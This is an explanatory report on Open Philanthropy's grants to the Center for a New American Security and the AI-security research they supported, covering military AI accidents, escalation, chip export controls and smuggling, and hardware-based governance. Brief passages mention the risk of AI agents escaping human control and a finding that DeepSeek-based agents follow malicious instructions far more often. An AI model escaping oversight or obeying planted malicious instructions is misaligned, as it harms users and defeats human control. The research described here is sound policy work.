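# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for a New American Security for work on AI and security

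## The grants, their purposes and their place in CNAS's budget

Between August 2017 and June 2025, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended seven grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington. The grants total $14,376,356 and support work on the risks of advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). CNAS has used the money to study accidents with military AI, conflict between states, and government control of AI chips and the most capable models. The July 2022 and June 2025 grants make up about 94% of the total.

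### The three organisations

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a private foundation, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It funds work ranging from global health and farm animal welfare to what it calls global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and advanced AI. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said in a press release that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made all seven grants to CNAS before the name change.

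Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a digest of the foundation's tax filings, it held $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024 and had spent $377 million on charitable purposes in the previous twelve months. Tuna is its president and Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer, both unpaid.

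Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a bipartisan nonprofit with 45 to 50 full-time employees and seven research programmes, one of them on technology and national security. Richard Fontaine is chief executive, and Paul Scharre, who has directed much of the AI work, is executive vice president and director of studies. Many of its people have held senior government posts before or after their time there, which is a large part of its appeal to a donor who wants officials to hear an argument. CNAS keeps editorial control over all the work that donors fund.

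A staff member at Open Philanthropy, the grant investigator, looks into the work, and Open Philanthropy recommends an amount. A donor, usually Good Ventures, then approves the grant and pays it, often in instalments. Open Philanthropy first published the July 2022 grant as $4,816,710 over three years. Good Ventures' tax filing for the year to 30 June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation*, lists $1,533,869 paid to CNAS for AI policy and governance and a further $3,282,841 approved for future payment, which together equal the published sum. In April 2024 the grant rose by $332,688 to $5,149,398, the amount now shown in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, which gives no reason for the increase.

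### The seven grants

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Outreach by Richard Danzig on technological risks |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Renewal and expansion of Danzig's outreach |
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning grant to explore possible AI governance projects |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on risks from military AI, over 18 months |
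| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| June 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance (AI security and stability), over three years |
| Total | $14,376,356 | |

The total excludes a separate $250,000 grant for a CNAS report on strategic lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic. The June 2025 award is the latest known.

Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who also sat on CNAS's board, had already drafted a manuscript when the first grant came. Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* describes the $260,000 as funding for him to revise and publish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on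 Technological Risk*, the renewal paid for him to keep presenting those ideas to US officials and to present them to national security leaders abroad. CNAS's tax filings list $240,000 in pay to Danzig for fiscal year 2019 and $190,000 for 2020, but list him as an unpaid director for 2018 and 2022. The timing of the payments fits the grants, though the filings do not link them.

The three small awards of 2020 and 2021 shifted the funding towards Scharre and towards AI alone. The smallest funded CNAS to work out what it might do on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* describes the larger 2020 award as support for Scharre's projects, but doesn't specify them. The 2021 award was for a narrower task, which Open Philanthropy described as a working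 group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe who would look for confidence-building measures for military AI, the steps that states take to make miscalculation and accidental conflict less likely.

The July 2022 grant was worth more than five times all the earlier grants combined, and the next one was about 60% larger than that. Good Ventures presents the 2025 award as a continuation of the 2022 support. Several CNAS research programmes work jointly in this field. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists subjects including the safety of military AI, Chinese decision-making on AI and stability, and the use of US economic tools to shape how AI spreads.

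### Who paid for Scharre's initiative

CNAS started its AI programme before Open Philanthropy began supporting it. On 25 July 2017 CNAS announced the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, under Scharre, to study how AI would change conflict and the balance of power. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz 2017) lists reports, briefings and an all-day conference that autumn as planned work, and does not name a funder.

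The first Open Philanthropy grant to CNAS came a month later, but the record does not support a connection between the two. In late 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, the grant investigator for both of that year's awards to CNAS, listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. His list includes four grants to CNAS, with one in 2017 and one in 2018 for Danzig, and two in 2020 for Scharre. The grant of about $400,000 therefore dates from 2018 and paid for Danzig's outreach. Open Philanthropy lists no grant for Scharre's initiative during the initiative's first three years.

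The earliest known outside money for work of this kind came from Carnegie Corporation of New York. The foundation's grant record, *Center for a New American Security*, shows a 24-month grant from September 2018 for a project on AI and international security, meant to bring together academics, business people and policy experts and to lay the foundations of a field. The source of the initiative's funding between July 2017 and September 2018 is not public.

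Carnegie funded the subject again in September 2021, the month of Open Philanthropy's working-group grant, when it gave CNAS 18 months of support for Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. The participants were to draft agreements on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and on stopping incidents between autonomous systems from escalating. The two grants are so similar in date, length, participants and aim that they probably supported the same talks. If so, Open Philanthropy's $101,187 paid for only part of the project. Carnegie renewed its support in 2023 and 2024.

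### Why Open Philanthropy gave the money

Open Philanthropy explained the smaller grants better than the large ones. It said it supported the first Danzig grant partly because it broadly agreed with him, for example that the national security community should spend more time on emerging risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience in that community made him a particularly good person to carry the message there. The published descriptions of the 2022 and 2025 grants, which account for nearly all the money, are two sentences each and give no reasons for the grants. Readers have to infer the reasons from the general criteria that Muehlhauser set out alongside his list in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

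He starts from transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy funds governance work that it thinks may improve the outcome of such a change, chiefly by making catastrophe less likely. Grantees need not share this concern or even be interested in transformative AI. This matters for CNAS, a think tank whose staff mostly write about nearer and more tractable problems.

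Muehlhauser names four kinds of work that tend to qualify:

- research on how AI may develop and on which policy goals would help
- research and advocacy for goals that Open Philanthropy has already come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems
- building up the field, by finding and supporting capable people and institutions
- advice and training for governments and companies, especially on issues such as technology competition between great powers

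CNAS could qualify under any of the four, and the fourth comes close to a description of what it does.

Muehlhauser offers an episode from 1991 as a model of success. The Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the danger. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one of them, Ash Carter, helped to draft the law that followed. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses the case only as an example of what technology governance can achieve and does not suggest that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. A grant to CNAS would still have to work in the same way, by funding reports that lead to briefings and then to law. He accepts that Open Philanthropy may never fund anything as effective,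 a risk it takes under its policy of "hits-based giving", in which a few large successes justify many failures.

A policy of that kind can accommodate grants that achieve nothing, but it cannot so easily accommodate grants that do harm. Muehlhauser says he encountered "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad in the long run, more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other fields. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards.

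He illustrates the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or $25,000 per unit. The second has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of doing nothing:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

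or $50,000 per unit. The second grant is still twice as likely to help greatly as to harm greatly, yet each unit of benefit costs twice as much. Push the chance of harm up to 40% and the expected value falls to zero, however cheap the grant.

Muehlhauser adds that the effect is often enough to make Open Philanthropy drop a goal. To judge the CNAS grants, a reader therefore needs estimates of the chance that the policies CNAS promotes do harm and the chance that anyone adopts them. Open Philanthropy has published neither estimate. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of the intermediate goals it favoured, because its views were still changing.

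### Open Philanthropy's weight at CNAS

CNAS put its operating budget for fiscal year 2023 at $13.6 million, and the Good Ventures payment of $1,533,869 equaled about 11% of that. For 2024, Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a compilation of donors' tax filings, lists a Good Ventures payment of $1,918,660. ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc* shows that CNAS spent $13.8 million that year, so the payment equaled about 14% of its spending.

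Both percentages are approximate. Good Ventures closes its books at the end of June and CNAS at the end of September, so a payment made in the summer of 2022 would fall in the foundation's 2023 accounts but CNAS's 2022 accounts. CNAS's tax filing also shows lower spending for fiscal year 2023, $11.8 million, which would raise that year's share to 13%. Revenue is a worse basis for comparison because American nonprofits generally record an unconditional multi-year pledge in full in the year they receive it. CNAS's revenue rose from $11.5 million in 2021 to $18.7 million in 2022, and the July 2022 grant may well explain much of the increase.

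The share has probably grown since. Spread evenly over three years, the 2025 grant comes to about $2.8 million a year, or a fifth of what CNAS spent in 2024. Payments to CNAS made up only about half of one per cent of the $321 million in grants that Good Ventures paid in the year to June 2023. That year it also paid $17.9 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $26.7 million in general support to the RAND Corporation, two other institutions that advise the US government on technology and security.

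Among the foundations in Grantable's compilation, Good Ventures is the largest donor to CNAS, although its payments there cover only two years:

| Foundation | Recorded total, 2019–2024 | Years with recorded grants |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $3,452,529 | 2023–2024 |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $2,122,946 | 2020–2024 |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | $1,213,000 | 2020–2024 |
| MacArthur Foundation | $875,000 | 2020–2021 |
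| Foundation to Promote Open Society | $805,115 | 2020–2024 |

In 2024 alone, Good Ventures gave CNAS nearly three times as much as the next largest donor, Smith Richardson. Smith Richardson's recent grants are for general operating support, which CNAS can spend as it likes, while the Good Ventures money is for AI policy.

This ranking leaves out most of CNAS's income. The compilation records $12.2 million in grants from 2019 to 2024, about a sixth of the $78 million in contributions that CNAS reported for those fiscal years. It largely omits companies, governments and individuals. It also shows no Good Ventures payment before 2023, despite the three small grants of 2020 and 2021, so either it has gaps or another donor paid those grants. For fiscal year 2020, InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, lists four donors in CNAS's top band of $500,000 or more: the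 arms maker Northrop Grumman, the Quadrivium Foundation, Smith Richardson and the US State Department. Good Ventures is thus a leading donor among many, and by a wide margin the largest known source of CNAS's money for AI.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded AI work at CNAS on a smaller scale. It gave $100,000 in 2023 for a study of an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a later grant of $156,770 for work on how the US government could detect a dangerous AI system and contain the damage after its release. Founders Pledge said it chose CNAS for its access to senior officials, several of whom had once worked there. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for choosing Danzig.

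## Reports on accidents, escalation and catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy's first grant to CNAS allowed Richard Danzig to produce the CNAS report *Technology Roulette* (2018), which argues that the US military's pursuit of better technology than any rival will make some kinds of disaster more likely. This main worry recurs in much of CNAS's later work on AI. CNAS has since published several reports on related dangers, some with money from Open Philanthropy and some from Carnegie Corporation or Founders Pledge.

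### Danzig on superiority and security

Danzig notes that nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks all led to accidents, sabotage and unintended effects, even when their owners took great care. He expects the same from AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems because they are complex, opaque and new, and because they interact with one another. He concludes that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

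Military superiority, usually sought to deter attack, gives no protection against a software fault in another country's weapons, because deterrence only works on an enemy who is deciding whether to attack. Superiority may make such faults more common, because other countries soon copy new weapons, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Each new owner also adds encounters between systems that nobody has tested together. Going from three militaries with autonomous ships to nine raises the number of possible pairings from three to 36.

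Danzig thinks that always having a human take the final decision offers little protection, and less each year, though officials often point to this safeguard in reply. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, explains that commanders now see the battlefield mostly through screens, so they have no independent check on what the computers show them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for a threat. The battery's crew did not override the computer in time, and both airmen on the jet died. The US Army then took its Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

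In Danzig's own example, from 1914, a human was in the loop but had no usable choice. The Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals said no, because changing the intricate mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos.

Danzig asks the Pentagon to plan for accidents with some of the energy it spends on preparing for attack. He wants engineers to design for failure from the start, since the insecurity of digital networks shows how costly it is to add controls once everyone depends on a system. An off switch is one such feature. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, had one that shut it down after a set time. Danzig also reprints a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, used before launching new programmes. It includes these questions:

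- How long would a major competitor need to turn the technology into a weapon?
- How might foreign intelligence misread the programme?
- If someone stole or copied the technology, would the United States regret having developed it?

His most demanding recommendation is that the United States help its opponents control their systems, through agreed reporting of accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. A pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory could do as much harm in the United States as in the rival's country.

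Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so he cannot say how much superiority a country should trade for safety. Researchers also disagree about whether such accidents are unavoidable. Normal accidents theory holds that complex, tightly linked systems will fail whatever their operators do, while high reliability theory holds that good organisations can prevent most failures. Danzig is closer to normal accidents theory. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, links military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, which they could in principle correct. It discusses the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew mishandled its computerised steering before a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors.

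### Would caution help a rival?

The blog post *Cypherpunks: The Vast Conflict* (2018) praises Danzig and shares his doubts about humans in the loop, but it raises an objection about China. If the United States tested its weapons for longer, or declined to build something it might regret, and China did neither, the United States would be disadvantaged by its caution and still face the risk of Chinese accidents. The post concludes that the United States is in a race it cannot leave by slowing technology down. It also argues that governments have little power to slow technology, because a military drone is now almost the same machine as a consumer one.

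Danzig does not ask the United States to stop pursuing military superiority, which CNAS's launch notice for *Technology Roulette* calls "an appropriate priority". Off switches and accident planning take effort but need not reduce capability much. He adds that no country keeps a monopoly on a technology for long, as the spread of the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft shows, so everyone has to live with a dangerous design once others copy it. He also thinks Cold War arms control made the world safer, though verification was laborious. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas many experts in the 1960s expected dozens to have them.

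This answers the objection for measures that take little time. It is less convincing for Matheny's question about regret, which matters only if officials sometimes hold back, and for cooperation, which requires the rival's consent. Danzig has since put more weight on speed. In July 2025 he told ChinaTalk, in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the first country to use AI to attack and defend software gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country could protect its own systems early and plant exploits in an opponent's as a deterrent. But hidden code in a rival's networks could cause the kind of unforeseen interaction that worried him in 2018.

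Paul Scharre gave a bolder answer in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that the real danger was that the perception of a race would push every country into deploying unsafe systems, not that a country would fall behind. The disagreement is over whether a country loses more by coming second or by deploying a system that fails, and nobody has measured either loss. Specialists have become more concerned. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

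### Scharre's research agenda

Danzig wrote about dangerous technologies in general. Scharre's Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, which had no known Open Philanthropy funding in its first three years, dealt only with AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* groups its questions under five headings:

- **Shifting power:** which states, companies and armed groups gain from AI, and how quickly it spreads among them
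- **The character of conflict:** how AI changes the speed, lethality and controllability of war
- **Crisis stability:** whether AI gives states a reason to strike first, or makes fighting harder to contain
- **AI safety:** whether enemies can fool or corrupt military systems, and whether competition leads to a "race to the bottom" in safety
- **Cooperation:** what would lead rivals to work together, and how they would react to a shock such as an accident

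The agenda takes one position, that a rush for AI without concern for safety would harm everyone. A task force of former officials, business leaders and academics advised the initiative, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The task force's chairs were Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Sarah Sewall of IQT, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies.

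### How automated systems could escalate a crisis

Scharre compares a crisis that machines make worse to a flash crash in financial markets. Trading algorithms react to one another within microseconds and occasionally make a market crash in minutes. Regulators limit the damage with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when a price moves too fast. A "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash, and, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018), battlefields have no circuit breakers.

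In a hypothetical case, two navies send autonomous patrol boats into the same disputed waters. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. The other navy's software classifies the swerve as an attack and moves its own boats into firing position, which the first navy's software treats as preparation for an attack. Both programs follow their instructions correctly. The fault is in how they interact, which neither navy could test because each keeps its software secret. The boats may open fire before a commander looks at a screen, and neither side can tell whether the other meant to attack.

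Michael Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), trace the danger to three sources: broad effects of AI on warfare, the limits of machine learning, and particular missions such as nuclear operations. Machine learning tends to fail in conditions unlike its training data, and enemies create such conditions on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more a country trusts its ability to retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI adoption will probably be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because it already moves at machine speed. He thought a total ban on autonomous weapons unlikely and preferred military circuit breakers.

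No known conflict has started through runaway escalation between two automated forces, and the argument that one could still rests largely on the comparison with markets. The Patriot deaths show that automation can kill by mistake, but they involved an automated system on only one side.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions. They usually govern how forces behave and communicate rather than how many weapons each side has. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Carnegie paid for their report, as Scharre said at a CNAS event (2021).

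American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The 1972 agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required vessels to signal their intentions. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents.

Similar rules could interrupt the patrol boat crisis at several points. Boats would keep at least a fixed distance from foreign vessels, a limit that software may follow more reliably than an aggressive captain would. They would also show an agreed signal whenever software was in control. Each navy would know in advance how the other's boats respond to a sudden turn, and could program its own accordingly. If two boats collided anyway, a direct line between commanders would let one side report a malfunction and give the other a reason to wait.

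Compliance would be easier to check than with most AI rules, because outsiders can observe a boat's distance and signals but not its code. Deceit is a bigger problem. As Lawfare notes, states can lie more easily when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A government could order a provocation and blame the software. Negotiators could hold each state responsible for what its machines do, whatever the cause, but that would discourage states from reporting malfunctions honestly.

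An agreement of this kind can help two governments that want to avoid a fight. It would do little about the spread of autonomous weapons, which Helen Toner named as a separate danger in CNAS's *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*. Toner had earlier been Open Philanthropy's investigator for Danzig's first grant. The agreement was still a proposal in 2023, when Founders Pledge funded a study of it.

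Open Philanthropy's working group, which was to include Russian and Chinese experts, had the same general purpose. It is unclear what the group produced. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant lists no members or planned publication, and CNAS's project pages do not credit any work to the group. The Horowitz and Scharre report appeared eight months before the grant, so the group cannot have produced it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came about five months into the 18-month grant and probably made meetings harder. Groups like this often keep their discussions private, so the lack of a known report does not prove that this one achieved nothing.

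### From AI safety to AI security

Open Philanthropy later supported a broader CNAS project, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*. Its staff set out to study how governments could control AI through computing hardware, how to prevent catastrophic accidents and unauthorised use, and how China and Russia make decisions about military AI. They also worked on how the Pentagon should test machine learning systems, mostly through direct contact with defence officials and scientists, so published reports cover only part of the work.

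Coefficient Giving supports the successor project, AI Security and Stability. The project keeps the work on hardware, military AI and China, drops the separate study of Russia and adds economic policy. CNAS now gives more prominence to the most capable models, including the risk that AI agents escape human control, which brings the project closer to its funder's reasons for caring about AI. The project also aims to preserve US "advantage and leverage" in computing hardware, a goal absent from the earlier project's description.

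CNAS presented *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, as a report from the earlier project, so Open Philanthropy probably supported it, though this is not certain. Drexel and Withers wrote it as a primer because they thought policymakers were hearing about many severe AI hazards without a clear way to define, distinguish and rank them. Two months later, CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) examined warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons. It appears on the project's reading list, but the list also includes the Carnegie-funded report of 2021, so being listed is not evidence that Open Philanthropy funded a report.

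At least one AI developer has acted on such warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. The decision reflects Anthropic's judgment of the risk and does not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

### Government preparedness

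Egan, Michaels and Withers asked in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) whether the US government could cope with a serious AI incident. They compared existing arrangements, including the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, with three abilities they thought a government needs: to see risks coming, change policy quickly and contain damage. Founders Pledge funded the study.

They found that companies held most of the expertise and that voluntary sharing of information with the government would probably not be enough. They recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. They also recommended that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and that they work with other countries, including adversaries, on responding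 to AI incidents in real time. This last recommendation was a narrower version of what Danzig had proposed.

They argued partly from the speed of AI progress, writing that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take people five minutes and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. These figures match the evaluator METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, so they overstate what a user could rely on.

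Voluntary arrangements have had some value, though. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before its release, which gave outsiders an independent estimate of what the model could do.

### The risks of Chinese models

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026) credits Coefficient Giving in its acknowledgments. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, consulted dozens of experts in interviews or at a roundtable, and assessed systems from seven Chinese developers. He distinguishes three groups of risks: military, cyber and biological dangers; censorship and espionage; and economic dependence. The harm can come from the Chinese state using the systems directly, or from foreign users adopting cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

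Remler found that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations and that each new model followed Communist Party ideology more closely. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of each advanced Chinese model. It had published three by June 2026. His other recommendations include cybersecurity alerts, classified testing and monthly meetings with allies. None of his six recommendations involves talks with Beijing, which Danzig had considered essential.

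Remler argues that policymakers should judge Chinese models by what they can do, whether or not American ones are better. This usefully corrects the idea that an American lead makes the country safe, but it does not show how much danger a Chinese model adds. American companies also release models with open weights, and if those can do the same harm, restricting the Chinese ones removes only part of the problem. Remler accepts that any capable system without safeguards carries some of the risks, but he thinks the larger ones come from China's political system.

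His point about foreign users fits a statement by Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, who said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for its customer service agent. The figure for DeepSeek is weaker evidence. It matches a result that CAISI published in September 2025 for a model released that May, and Chinese developers have since released much newer systems.

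Remler also described the party as eager to spread its AI abroad. That may be changing. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thinks Beijing's draft export controls could mark a shift away from open weights.

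## Reports on chips, export controls and rules for frontier models

Many of CNAS's authors think the best way for a government to limit dangerous AI is to control compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Open Philanthropy funded much of their work on compute. Four reports credit it in their acknowledgments: two papers on chip smuggling, Paul Scharre's projection of training compute, and Janet Egan's study of compute and American power. CNAS's summary of a fifth report, on controls built into chips, lists no funder. That report came out during the July 2022 grant, so Open Philanthropy may have supported it too.

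### Why regulators look to chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model and send it abroad in minutes, but AI chips are physical objects that officials can count. Few firms can make these chips, and training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of them. According to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the American company Nvidia holds about 90% of the market for AI chips in data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced chips for American firms, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The United States has influence over all three companies.

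### US controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that complied with the rules because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, officials thought these chips were nearly as good for training as the banned ones, so in October 2023 they dropped the connection-speed test and judged chips mainly by total performance and performance density. Further rules in December 2024 covered more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips.

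The broadest measure was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely, China and Russia could buy none, and most other countries faced caps. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of powerful models, the files that contain what a model has learned, and required cloud companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models on rented chips. Poland, Israel and India objected to being placed in the middle tier. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, and Chinese firms can still lawfully rent advanced American chips.

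Policy on sales to China has since loosened. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials review such exports case by case. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a forecast that the British think tank BISI wrote after the change, predicts that smuggling prosecutions will push Washington back towards tighter rules.

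### How many chips do smugglers move?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist first estimated the scale of smuggling in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They thought only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year, but that a determined effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, did not know where exported chips were supposed to be. Grunewald and Fist proposed a registry of owners and random inspections, in which an owner would have to produce a selected chip at short notice. If S is the number of exported chips, N the number of smuggled chips worth detecting and p the desired confidence, the number of inspections is

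ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad have been smuggled, inspectors would need to check 229 chips at random to have about a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the smuggled chips, so 229 draws have only about a 10% chance of missing them all. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, and the paper estimates that a full programme would cost about $11 million annually. The method would reveal large-scale smuggling without having to find every chip, but it depends on a complete registry.

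By 2025 journalists had reported much larger operations. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist describe an order for about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company with its own website, and rented space in a data centre so the chips would be there if Nvidia sent inspectors. Weeks later the chips went to China.

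The authors modelled two routes for smuggling chips into China in 2024 and ran thousands of simulations with different values for each unknown. On the first route, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. The authors assumed that 38 to 150 vendors inside China each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. On the second route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert at least 40% of them. The authors gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route was in use, 20% that both were, and 5% that the whole framework was wrong. Their median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

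The result depends heavily on sales per vendor. On the shell-company route, the geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total. But the press reports the authors collected suggested an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 a year. The authors had reasons to go higher, since individual reported deals involved 2,000 to 4,800 chips and large smugglers may avoid attention. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is still much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

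Smuggling was only one gap in the controls. The authors' median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Most of the rest came from legal H20 sales and Huawei's chips, many of which TSMC had made. Egan writes that Huawei illegally obtained more than 2.9 million chips from TSMC through a shell company.

Grunewald and Fist recommended six remedies:

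- closer checks on buyers by Nvidia and its distributors
- a duty to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad
- software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China
- more help for BIS from the intelligence agencies
- rewards for whistleblowers and a right for private citizens to sue violators
- a larger BIS budget, rising from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested

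The budget request is easy to justify. BIS spent about $55 million enforcing all its export controls in 2024, less than half the value of the Malaysian order, and had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, favours certified distributors and approved shippers, who would tag chips at the point of sale. This would require no change to the chips, but it would do less to stop a buyer who passes every check and diverts the chips later.

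Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks. That claim is hard to reconcile with Singapore's arrest of three people over servers worth $390 million.

### Checks built into the chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes that AI chips enforce some rules themselves. The design works roughly as follows:

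1. The manufacturer builds a protected security module into each data centre chip. In systems of this kind the module usually holds a secret key that identifies the chip.
2. The module checks that the chip is running genuine, up-to-date software.
3. Where the rules require it, the module also looks for an operating licence for that particular chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.
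4. If the software is out of date or the licence has expired, the module stops the chip from working.
5. The owner can have the chip send a signed report on what it is running, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the data or the model.

Much of this technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps in a similar way, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

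A location check is simpler, and Grunewald and Fist think a software update could add it to existing chips. A trusted server sends the chip a query and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make a chip in Beijing answer a server in Singapore faster than the signal can travel. The result would go to the chip's designer or to BIS, which would treat repeated failure to answer as a reason to investigate.

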